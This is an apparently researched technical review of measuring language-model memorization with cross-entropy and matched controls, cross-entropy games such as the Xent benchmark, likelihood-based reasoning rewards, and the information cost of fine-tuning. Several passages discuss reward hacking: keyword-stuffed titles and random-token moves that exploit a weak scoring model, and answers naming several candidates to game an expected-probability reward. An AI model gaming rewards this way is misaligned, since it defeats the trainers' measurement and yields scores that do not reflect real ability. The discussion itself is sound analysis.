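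If p(s) is at most α, the researcher concludes that the model has memorized the passage.

Suppose there are 19 controls, α is 10%, and the three highest control scores are 0.004, 0.0009 and 0.0002. A passage with a score of 0.002 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%, and it passes. A passage with a score of 0.0005 has two controls above it and a p-value of 15%, so it fails. The threshold is therefore the second-highest control score, 0.0009, or about 10 bits of cross-entropy. In general, the threshold is the control score at rank K, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down, and a passage must score higher than that to pass.

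The calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If the passage under test were another unseen passage of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would have a 10% chance of landing in the top two. A claim at the 1% level needs at least 99 controls, because with 19 the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

With matched controls, prompts that reveal the text no longer lead to false claims of memorization, because they raise the control scores too. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones, so success on this task is not evidence of memorization. The unseen passages serve as the control here, as the randomized BERT models did for factual prompts.

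A passage that fails the test may still be memorized. Another prompt might cause the model to produce it, or training might have raised its probability but left it within the range of the controls. The test limits false positives but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses.

The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the tested passages. If the controls are harder to predict for a reason other than being unseen, such as a more unusual topic, the threshold will be too low and unseen passages will pass too often. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will usually be too high, and the test will miss some memorized passages without passing more unseen ones. α applies to each passage separately, so if 5,000 unseen passages are tested at 0.1%, about five would pass by chance.

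### Wikipedia endings of 10 and 50 tokens

Cooper and colleagues applied this to the pretrained OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The prompt was always 50 tokens long, and the target was the next 10 or 50 tokens.

Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token endings from the training data and about 1.8% of those from the unseen control passages. Prediction alone could therefore account for about 24% of the matches in the training data, all of which would have been counted as memorization in a study without controls. With 50-token endings, greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of those from the training data and only one of the 5,000 from the controls, a passage that turned out to contain older text.

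Scoring endings by their probability found more memorization than greedy decoding did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold for 10-token endings was 0.95, because the model predicts many unseen endings of that length with near certainty. For 50-token endings it was only 0.0000089, or about 17 bits for the whole ending. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 2.64% of the training passages counted as memorized with the long endings and 1.06% with the short ones, even though the model reproduced far fewer of the long endings. Greedy decoding's rate for the long endings was less than a third of the 2.64% found by probability, so it missed most of the cases.

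Even among these 5,000 controls, a manual check aided by an AI agent found 12 that contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the share of memorized 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, the strictest level the sample allows. At that level, the threshold is the single highest control score, so a few contaminated controls can hide most of the effect.

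### Books that no sampling would recover

Questions about one book need a different design, because there is no population of books to sample from. Cooper and colleagues chose four books from Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They moved a 100-token window through each book and scored the last 50 tokens in each window given the first 50.

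The threshold for each pair is the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This excludes passages that the newer book took from older sources. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in Llama's training data. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with the thresholds also converted to bits.

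| Book in the training data | Threshold for 50 tokens | In bits | Share of the book memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 70 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 90 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 | almost none |

The thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A passage with probability 10⁻²¹ takes about 1.4 bits per token, which is low for prose that a model has never seen. In the newer Dan Brown novel, no 50-token passage of original text took fewer than 70 bits.

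Random sampling would never produce most of these passages. At a thousand attempts per second, reaching a 95% chance of generating a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling could recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, so more than four-fifths of the memorized text is detectable only from the probabilities. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the threshold and that someone could also generate in a realistic number of attempts. A systematic search through likely continuations can do somewhat better than random sampling. Using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered some passages that 100,000 random samples would probably miss, but these made up only about 2% of the book.

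The evidence for the books is weaker than for Wikipedia in one respect, because each threshold is the maximum from a single control book and has no false-positive rate. A difference in style between an author's earlier and later books could therefore affect the comparison, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When Cooper and colleagues raised the thresholds 100,000-fold, the shares for the first three books fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. And only one window passed in *Killer Instinct*, so the method doesn't flag every older book.

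### Counting memorized bits with two models

Another way to allow for predictability is to score the same text with a second model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the model under test with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The number of memorized bits in a text x is

(bits for x under the reference model) − (bits for x with both models available)

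When both models are available, the passage is encoded with whichever gives the shorter code. If a passage takes 150 bits under the reference model and 90 under the tested one, the tested model has memorized 60 bits of it. If it takes 170 bits under the tested model, the memorized amount is zero. This is a cross-entropy reduction from changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic produces the answer without having memorized it. A good reference model predicts the digits too, so few bits count as memorized. Their main objection to the adversarial compression ratio is that it doesn't correct for what a reference model can predict. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a request to count to 1,000 would yield a very high ratio, but they set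 such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

The result depends on the reference model. A weak one makes the tested model's general ability to predict text look like memorization. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's training data. Such a model may have memorized some of the same passages, which would make the count too low.

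They avoided the problem by training on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits, and a model could encode it in fewer only by memorizing some of it. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The total memorized rose with the size of the set and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

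The amount a model could memorize was roughly proportional to its number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing every parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not store the strings as efficiently as possible.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got about 0.8. Measured capacity also varies with repetition. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier experiments with invented facts found 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit with 100 repetitions. The figure of 3.6 therefore depends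 on the set-up, and the capacity for text that a model sees only once or twice is probably lower.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives another example of a saving that comes from a poor baseline. It measures the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the original model stays fixed. Before training, the cross-entropy of random 704-bit strings under Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 1,068 bits. Training an adapter on a large set of random strings cut this to about 840 bits even for strings it had never seen, so that saving of more than 200 bits can't come from memorizing them. The paper counts only the amount by which cross-entropy falls below 704 bits, which is zero for these strings.

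If 3.6 bits per parameter held for large models, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage. Most passages therefore couldn't leave a detectable trace. Morris and colleagues predict on this basis that for modern models, cross-entropy can't be used to distinguish an average training passage from an unseen one. This fits the Wikipedia result, where fewer than 3% of the training passages stood out.

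However, models memorize some passages much more than others. In a 20-million-parameter model that Morris and colleagues trained mostly on English web text, the most memorized passages tended to contain rare words, often in other languages. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from a single token. The training set had no exact duplicates, so repeated copies can't explain this.

Morris and colleagues also found that as the training set grew, the rate at which models reproduced training passages fell until it almost equaled the rate for unseen text. They concluded that the remaining successes came from generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates of training passages from the unseen text, so some apparent generalization may be memory. They add that a negative result from one extraction procedure doesn't imply a negative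 result from others. Under both teams' methods, though, if a model reproduces training passages and matched unseen passages at the same rate, reproducing a passage is no evidence that the model memorized it.

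## Games and training rewards based on cross-entropy

In the experiments so far, researchers or search programs supplied the prompts. A language model can also write prompts and be scored by how many bits they save on a target text. Hongler and Emil built a family of games on this idea to rank models and eventually train them. Other groups reward a model during training for reasoning that makes the right next words more probable. In most of the games, the player sees the target text first and can put information from it into the prompt, whereas a model rewarded for its reasoning usually has to write before it sees the target.

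### The reverse-prompt game

In the reverse-prompt game, a player receives a text s and writes a short prefix t. The reward is

log₂ P(s | t)

under a fixed scoring model, which Hongler and Emil call the judge. The reward is zero at best, when the scoring model is certain of the text. The benchmark version pays the cross-entropy reduction instead, with an empty prefix as the baseline. For any one text, both rewards rank the prefixes in the same order because they differ only by a constant. Over many texts, the reduction varies less, since a player no longer loses points for drawing a text that is hard to predict.

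Suppose the text is "The ferry left at dawn, and by noon the island was out of sight", which takes 60 bits after an empty prefix. The table shows four possible moves, with invented numbers. The last column subtracts half of the prefix's own cross-entropy, which is the penalty in one variant of the game.

| Prefix | Bits for the text | Bits saved | Bits for the prefix | Saved minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
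| A story | 57 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Sailing away one morning | 44 | 16 | 26 | 3 |
| boat sunrise sailing sea midday | 38 | 22 | 60 | −8 |
| ferry dawn island noon | 30 | 30 | 52 | 4 |

Copying the text's rarer words saves the most bits, and in this example it wins even with the penalty. Hongler and Emil therefore allow at most 10 tokens and forbid words that occur in the text. That rules out the last prefix. Of the remaining prefixes, the list of near-synonyms saves the most bits, but the penalty moves it to last place and puts the readable phrase first. A game meant to produce summaries therefore needs both the ban on copied words and the penalty.

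### Variants and constraints

Other variants change the target. In one, the player writes a single prefix for three unrelated stories and receives the sum of the savings. In another, the reward is twice the saving on one story minus the saving on a second, so the prefix must suit the first story but not the second. Hongler and colleagues also describe a search for what several texts have in common, in which the prefix must make the texts more probable together while being hard to predict from any one of them.

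In one two-player game, White sees a story and writes up to 20 tokens. Black must then find a good 10-token prefix for the story without using any of White's words, so White tries to guess which words Black will need.

All rewards are sums and differences of cross-entropies, and most rules require such a combination to be at least zero. For example, a rule can require a text to take fewer bits to encode after the player's prefix than without it. To check a rule written in ordinary language, the program uses the scoring model to verify whether a statement about the move is true. A weak scoring model will often get this wrong. Hongler and Emil also allow ordinary code to check simple rules, such as a word limit.

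In the 2025 games, a player who keeps breaking a rule loses. The 2026 version for training uses soft constraints instead. If a constraint's sum S is positive, the player receives S/λ, and if it is negative, λS, where λ is a fixed number above 1. With λ = 2, meeting a constraint by 6 bits gives a reward of 3, and missing it by 6 bits gives −12. This way, the player gets useful feedback even from an illegal move.

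Hongler and Emil prove that all their games with full information can be built from the reverse-prompt game by cutting and joining texts, running games one after another, making one player's gain another's loss, and turning a reward into a constraint. The theorem shows how much the notation can express, but not that playing well requires general ability.

### How players can exploit the score

A ban on shared words still allows closely related ones. In the *Xent Creative Prompting Game*, an online game from Xent Labs, the group behind these games, players write a title for a short story. The score is the amount the title lowers the story's cross-entropy plus the amount the story lowers the title's, both measured with Qwen3. For the sample story, which is about a mathematical cow, the title "cow mathematics" scores 26.3, while "skilled geometer cow morning beautiful physics greetings" scores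 50.8.

The second title is a list of keywords, several of them variations on the story's words "skills", "geometry", "beauty" and "physicists". It barely works as a title, but it scores nearly twice as much because each extra clue adds to the total. The two savings needn't be equal. The first title saves 15.3 on the story, but the story saves only 11.0 on the title.

Another weakness is that if a game rewards the player for writing text with high cross-entropy, the best moves look like random tokens. Training does little to make a model distinguish a probability of 2⁻³⁰ from one of 2⁻⁴⁰, yet the difference changes the score by 10 bits per token. Games that reward making a second story improbable can encourage the same kind of play.

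Hongler and Emil's remedy is to limit how surprising a token can be. They call a game well-posed if raising every probability below a threshold to that threshold doesn't change the best strategy. Their usual threshold is one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is the probability of guessing a token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no token can count for more than about 15.6 bits. The 2025 paper uses the threshold to exclude badly designed games, while Hongler and colleagues suggest applying it directly to the rewards in training.

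### The paradoxical game

In one of the badly designed games, White writes a string of 1,000 tokens, and Black then writes a prefix of 50 tokens. White's reward is the cross-entropy of the string given Black's prefix, and Black loses the same amount. White therefore tries to write a string that would stay improbable after any 50-token prefix.

We can show by counting that such strings exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵⁰ possible 50-token prefixes. After any one of them, at most 2ᵇ strings can have a cross-entropy of b bits or less, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. All the prefixes together can therefore bring at most 50,000⁵⁰ × 2ᵇ of the 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token strings down to b bits. So at least one string has a cross-entropy above roughly 14,800 bits whatever prefix Black writes.

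Suppose the scoring model itself plays White and, given the rules, finds the best string at least half the time. The rules take fewer than 50 tokens, so Black can submit them as the prefix. The string then has a probability of at least 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at most 1 bit, which contradicts the figure of 14,800 bits. The model therefore finds the best string less than half the time, even though its own probabilities determine which string that is. Hongler and Emil compare this to the paradox of "the shortest sentence that cannot be described in ten words".

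So no model can correctly answer every question about its own probabilities, though it might still report the probability of an ordinary sentence quite well. The proof applies only when the player is the scoring model and answers directly. A long calculation before the answer could lead to a string that is improbable right after the rules. In practice, the search for the best string would be too hard for any player long before the paradox mattered.

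### The Xent benchmark

Hongler and Emil first tested whether models can play at all. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 played the one-story game for 32 rounds, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. After each round, the players saw how many bits each token of the story had taken. Averaged over 20 samples, the best score so far rose for all four models until at least round 17. But that measure can never fall, and it would rise for a while even if a player guessed at random. On individual stories, scores sometimes stayed flat or got worse from one round to the next.

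Scores in bits aren't comparable across games, because saving 5 bits may be easy in one game and very hard in another. Hongler and Emil propose to normalize scores with a base model, whose progress over repeated rounds sets a series of levels for each game. Suppose there are 10 levels and 30 rounds. A player that finishes at level 6 scores 6, and one that reaches level 10 after 15 rounds scores 20, because it needed half the rounds. The normalized scores can then be averaged across games.

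The published software, *Xent Benchmark*, runs the games with GPT-2 by default. Users can choose another scoring model, add their own games and play themselves. Its leaderboard has one score for each of 12 models from 2025:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.86 |
| Grok 4 | 63.22 |
| GPT-5 | 62.77 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 62.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.65 |
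| Claude Opus 4 | 58.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 42.89 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 35.48 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.27 |

Xent Labs doesn't appear to have published a ranking with 2026 models. Within the GPT-5 family, larger models rank higher, as expected. The leaderboard has no margins of error, so the differences of about 3 points among the top four may not mean much. The gap between DeepSeek's two models is much larger. DeepSeek Reasoner works through a problem before it answers, which suggests that the games reward planning and search as well as a good sense of language.

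### Whose knowledge does the score measure?

Since GPT-2 calculates the bits, a player's knowledge raises its score only if GPT-2 can use it. Suppose a story describes a child with a fever and red spots but never names the disease. A strong player recognizes measles and writes "measles" as the prefix. If GPT-2 doesn't connect measles with the symptoms, that prefix saves no bits, and a vaguer one such as "a sick child" scores higher. The player does best if it can predict which prefix will save the most bits for a much weaker model.

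A high score therefore depends on GPT-2's associations and on the player's understanding of the story, ability to anticipate GPT-2, and use of feedback from earlier rounds. Only some of this is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Hongler and Emil usually assume that the judge is a strong pretrained model, and they accept that games such as chess don't work without one. They also see some value in weak judges, since getting around naive rule enforcement can be interesting in itself.

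Scoring the same prefixes with several models would help separate these factors. If a player's lead disappears under a stronger scoring model, the player was probably exploiting GPT-2's quirks. A search program that tries many prefixes and keeps the best would be another useful control. Xent Labs may already have one, since its web page *From Games to General Capabilities* describes solvers that find strong and often optimal moves. If a solver beat every chat model without understanding the stories, that would show that a high score doesn't require understanding.

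### Training on games, and what remains a postulate

Hongler and Emil also tested whether training on one game improves play at others. They trained three copies of Qwen3 8B, each on a different game: the one-story game, the three-story game, and the game that favors one story over another. They calculated the rewards with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Training on one game improved play at the others, but the one-story game helped with the favoring game more than the favoring game helped with the one-story game.

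This shows transfer between closely related games under one scoring model. The copies may have become better at summarizing, or they may have learned which words GPT-2 XL responds to. Tests on unrelated tasks or with another scoring model would help distinguish these two explanations.

Hongler and colleagues' 2026 proposal, cognitive training, goes much further. A second model would keep inventing new games, and at each step the main model would train on the most valuable one. The value of a new game is

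(qd + bp) / l

where q (quality) measures how much training on the new game improves play at the old games, and d (diversity) is high if the old games have taught little about the new one. The gain on an outside benchmark is b, p sets its weight, and l is the length of the game's code. In full, q is the total improvement on the old games raised to the power 1 − δ. The diversity term d is the improvement on the new game itself, divided by what the old games had already taught about it, raised to the power δ.

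Suppose δ is 1/2 and we leave out the outside benchmark. Training on a new game raises scores on the old games by 9 points in total and on the new game by 4, and earlier training had already raised the new game's score by 1. Then q is 3, d is 2, and if the game has 20 tokens of code, its value is 0.3. If earlier training had raised the new game's score by 4 points instead, d would be 1 and the value 0.15.

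The paper derives the formula from a list of assumptions, including that a game's value shouldn't change when all its scores are multiplied by a constant, and that quality and diversity are multiplied together. The formula is unique only if you accept all of them, and the derivation can't show that the method works.

The only experiment in the 2026 paper is a simulation without a language model. It has 256 imaginary games and 64 hidden skills, and each game adds fixed amounts to some of the skills. Over 2,048 training steps in 64 random worlds, choosing games by the formula beat choosing them at random if δ was large enough. With δ at zero, so that only quality counted, the formula did slightly worse than random choice. The simulation leaves out two of the main risks in real training, that practice can make a model worse at something and that a player can exploit a faulty score.

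The broader claims are postulates. One is that cross-entropy games can replace any series of training tasks with automatically checkable results, with almost no loss of skill. The supporting argument assumes a scoring model strong enough to judge those tasks, so that model has to handle much of the difficulty. Another is that a large enough model would keep discovering relevant new skills without limit. Hongler and colleagues support this by noting that they know of no text game with checkable results that people can play and large models can't learn. They also conjecture that the selection process will drop games that are easy to exploit, because these won't improve play in other games. They leave open how to train the model that invents the games.

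### Rewarding thoughts that predict the next token

Researchers have tested a related reward on real language models. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, let a model write a short chain of reasoning, or "thought", before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is

log P(next token | context, thought) − log P₀(next token | context)

where P₀ comes from a slowly changing copy of the model that predicts without a thought. After each training step, the program moves the copy 0.1% of the way toward the current model. The reward is a cross-entropy reduction for a single token. The model can't copy the token into its thought because it hasn't seen the token yet, so a helpful thought must draw on the context and on what the model has learned.

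An earlier method, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), rewards the model only when it predicts the next token correctly. The paper argues that such a simple rule is hard to exploit. But a thought that raises the correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.30 gets no reward if another token is still more likely. *RLP* would give it a reward of 4.9 bits.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues consider the slow copy a protection against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. They argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, and that using the current model as the baseline would make the reward collapse toward zero. According to their own formulas, however, the baseline has no effect on training. The program samples several thoughts for each position and compares each thought's reward with the group's average. All thoughts in a group have the same baseline,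 so it cancels out.

For example, suppose the correct token has probability 1/2 after one thought and 1/8 after another. If the baseline probability is 1/4, the rewards are +1 and −1 bits. If it is 1/16, they are +3 and +1 bits. With either baseline, the first thought is 1 bit above the average reward and the second is 1 bit below, so the model learns the same thing. Comparing with the baseline shows whether a thought helps at all, but training favors the better thought even if both are worse than none. Hongler and colleagues leave the baseline out when they describe *RLP* as a cross-entropy game.

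The main test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of text, with one randomly chosen token per document as the target. For comparison, another copy of the model continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. All the models then received the same post-training, first on worked examples and then with rewards for correct answers in mathematics. The table shows average scores in percent on mathematics and science benchmarks.

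| Qwen3-1.7B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Continued pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| *RLP* | 36.03 | 42.51 |

The reward therefore improved task accuracy. *RLP* also stayed ahead when continued pretraining used 35 times as much data to offset the extra compute needed to write thoughts. The paper's summary gives the gain over the original model as 19%, a relative figure equal to 5.7 percentage points. It also describes the gains as compounding with post-training, although the lead shrinks to 3.2 points afterward.

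The average includes the science tests twice, in two versions, and the mathematics tests once. Continued pretraining raised the average mathematics score from 24.35 to 30.77, while *RLP* raised it to 31.74, so most of *RLP*'s gain came from the training text. The methods differed much more on MMLU, where continued pretraining lowered the score from 50.08 to 41.95 and *RLP* raised it to 56.14.

*RLP* raised the average score of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 42.81 to 61.32. After post-training, the average is about 65.3 without *RLP* and 68.1 with it, so the lead shrinks from 18.5 points to less than 3. Post-training alone raised the model's MMLU score from 54.12 to 73.55. The low starting score must therefore have understated what the model could do with a little more training, and *RLP* probably recovered much of the same ability earlier.

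A reward for better next-token prediction doesn't guarantee improvement on every task. Before post-training, the score on MATH500 fell from 79.95 to 78.68, and the score on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 70.63 to 57.19. After post-training, the *RLP* model was ahead on both, but it was behind on the version of the science average that uses repeated sampling, at 64.83 against 66.86.

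### Rewards for reaching a known answer

Most of the 2026 methods score the reference answer to a question instead of the next token. *GeneralThinker* (2026) lets the model reason and answer, then replaces its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the question and the model's reasoning. A model that answers wrongly can still earn a partial reward if its reasoning made the reference answer more likely.

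Whether the reward uses the probability or its logarithm matters for hard questions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that VeriFree, a method from 2025, uses the probability itself. On average, this gives the same reward as sampling an answer and scoring it 1 for an exact match. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that, if the answer has only one correct wording, the estimate is at least as stable as one based on sampling.

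But the model learns nothing from VeriFree if the right answer starts with a probability close to zero. Suppose one chain of reasoning gives the answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in ten thousand. The probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, but their logarithms differ by 6.6 bits, so a reward based on logarithms is clearly higher for the second chain.

RLPR, another 2025 method, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Like perplexity, this average can hide a low probability on the token that matters. If three routine tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and the decisive one has 0.001, the average is still 0.68, while the whole answer has a probability of 0.0007. Direct Reasoning Optimization, which the survey also describes, gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary a lot from one chain of reasoning to another, so routine tokens count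 for less.

These methods compute rewards from the model's own probabilities, so they don't need a program that checks answers, which is hard to write outside mathematics and coding. They assume that capable models produce consistent outputs and can evaluate them, as *DARL* (2026) points out. If the model is wrong about which reasoning supports an answer, the reward will reinforce the mistake.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer instead of the reasoning. Their reward is the expected probability that the model would produce the reference answer given the answer it just wrote. A partly correct answer can earn part of the reward. They consider the method robust across many kinds of reasoning, but a player might exploit the reward by naming several candidates at once, since "Paris or Lyon" also makes "Paris" more probable.

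None of these rewards directly measures whether the reasoning is sound. A chain of errors that happens to end near the right answer gets the same reward as a valid argument, and so could a string that only the model can interpret, as with unreadable optimized prompts. P2S, another method in the survey, tries to guide the intermediate steps. It shows the model the answer and has it write reference solutions, keeps the one that makes the answer most probable, and rewards new reasoning for predicting parts of that solution. But a solution written this way can include the answer without deriving it, so a high probability for the answer is weak evidence that the steps lead to it.

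## Fine-tuning experiments: eliciting a skill or teaching it

In the tests of *RLP*, post-training alone raised a model's MMLU score by almost 20 points, probably by bringing out knowledge the model already had. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. We can't distinguish the two by accuracy, because models with a hidden skill and models without the skill both score low before training and can both score high afterward. If a prompt unlocks a skill with only a few bits of information, that suggests the model already had the skill. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, but it first requires counting the bits that training puts into the model.

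### Sending a model by sending the answers

Counting the bits in the changed parameters would give far too high a figure, because fine-tuning can change billions of numbers and most of those changes matter little. Prequential coding, which the statistician A. P. Dawid developed in 1984, avoids counting parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same starting model, training program and questions, but only Alice has the answers.

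Alice encodes the first answer with the model's probabilities and sends it. Both then train their copies of the model on that answer, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the second answer with the updated model. After the last answer, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model exactly, although she never sent him a single parameter. The total cost is

MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters after the first i − 1 examples, and ℓ is the cross-entropy of the answer yᵢ to the question xᵢ. MDL stands for minimum description length. Unlike a two-part description, this code never lists the model separately from the data. Even with a separate list, large networks can come out ahead. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that deep networks can compress their training data even when the count includes their parameters.

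Not all of these bits teach the model something. If the answers are partly random, even the fully trained model needs some bits for each new one. Donoway and colleagues subtract this remaining cost to get the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of training examples, θ* the final parameters, and L_test the average cross-entropy on new questions of the same kind. Training may make several passes through the examples, but only the first adds to the sum, because Bob already has the answers after that.

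Suppose there are five training examples. The table shows how many bits each answer takes just before the model trains on it. Models A and B learn the same task. In the last column, the answers are random labels from a set of 16.

| | Model A | Model B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Example 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Example 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
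| Sum (MDL) | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 × final test loss | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| EDL | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Models A and B both start at 4 bits per answer and end at 1 bit, so comparing their losses before and after training would not distinguish them. But B absorbed twice as many bits as A during training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) depicts a similar quantity as the area between the loss curve and its final level. It measures that level on the training examples instead of new ones, so the area would also count answers that the model has merely memorized.

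### Random answers, a decisive answer and the answer format

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what excess description length measures. In one, shown in the last column, the labels are random. Nothing the model learns from these labels helps with new questions, so the excess description length is zero however long training lasts.

This result assumes that the model starts with sensible probabilities and doesn't overfit. If it initially gave the 16 labels only a quarter of its total probability, the first answer would take 6 bits instead of 4, and the excess description length would be 2 bits just for learning which labels are in use. If the model memorized the five answers and became overconfident on new questions, the final loss could rise to 6 bits per answer, and the excess description length would be −10 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is nonnegative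 on average, but only for training in which no step makes the model worse on new data in expectation.

Another toy example shows how much a model can learn from a single answer. Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules for a task. For the first question, seven of the rules give the answer "no" and one gives "yes". The right answer is "yes", which takes 3 bits to encode and rules out all but one rule. If this rule is always right, the final loss is zero and the excess description length is 3 bits. Those 3 bits help with every later question. Similarly, one example might show a pretrained model which of its existing abilities to use.

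So a surprising yes-or-no answer can supply more than 1 bit, but the average can't exceed 1 bit and is 0.54 bits in this example. Mutual information is never greater than the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues overstate the point when they write that the mutual information between an answer and the rule can be large even if the answer has little entropy.

The format of the answers distorts the measurement here, as it does with prompts. Suppose the training answers all begin with "The answer is", and the model needs 20 bits in total to learn this. That adds 2 bits per example with 10 training examples, but only 0.2 with 100. The excess description length per example would therefore fall even if the model learned nothing about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format first.

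### A falling curve and a humped one

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by whether the excess description length per example falls or rises with more data. The models in the first table show both patterns. For training sets of one to five examples, the excess per example is 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6 bits for model A, and 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 bits for model B. These figures assume one pass through the data and a final loss after n examples equal to the loss on the next answer. A learned almost everything from the first example, so more data only spread the same 3 bits over more examples. B's early examples became more useful as more were added.

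A toy model of a task with K separate concepts gives the same hump. Each example shows one concept at random, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every question about it. The average excess description length per example is then about

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 4 bits each, this comes to 0.35 bits per example after 20 examples. It peaks at 1.2 after 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the concepts, and falls to 0.4 after 1,000. An experiment whose smallest training set had 300 examples would show only the decline, so a researcher could mistake teaching for elicitation.

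Donoway and colleagues say that a companion study found these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When the team shuffled the labels at random, the excess description length fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The team also taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation before training it on a related task. That task, which had looked like teaching, now looked like elicitation, and the model needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn it. This is the best evidence that the measure responds to earlier knowledge, because the team added that knowledge itself.

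*Bits That Count* (2026), which is probably that companion study, reports the same two patterns across several model families and sizes. Its tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

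The study also examined how much information adapters, small trainable additions to a fixed model, can absorb. According to Donoway and colleagues, an adapter performs clearly worse than full fine-tuning once the information it has to absorb exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would thus reach its limit at 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and at more than 10,000 bits for teaching. It is not obvious why the same adapter should reach its limit sooner when there is less to learn, and Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

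### A hundred parameters or 545 bytes

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the information in a simpler way, by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a score of 50% recovers half the gap.

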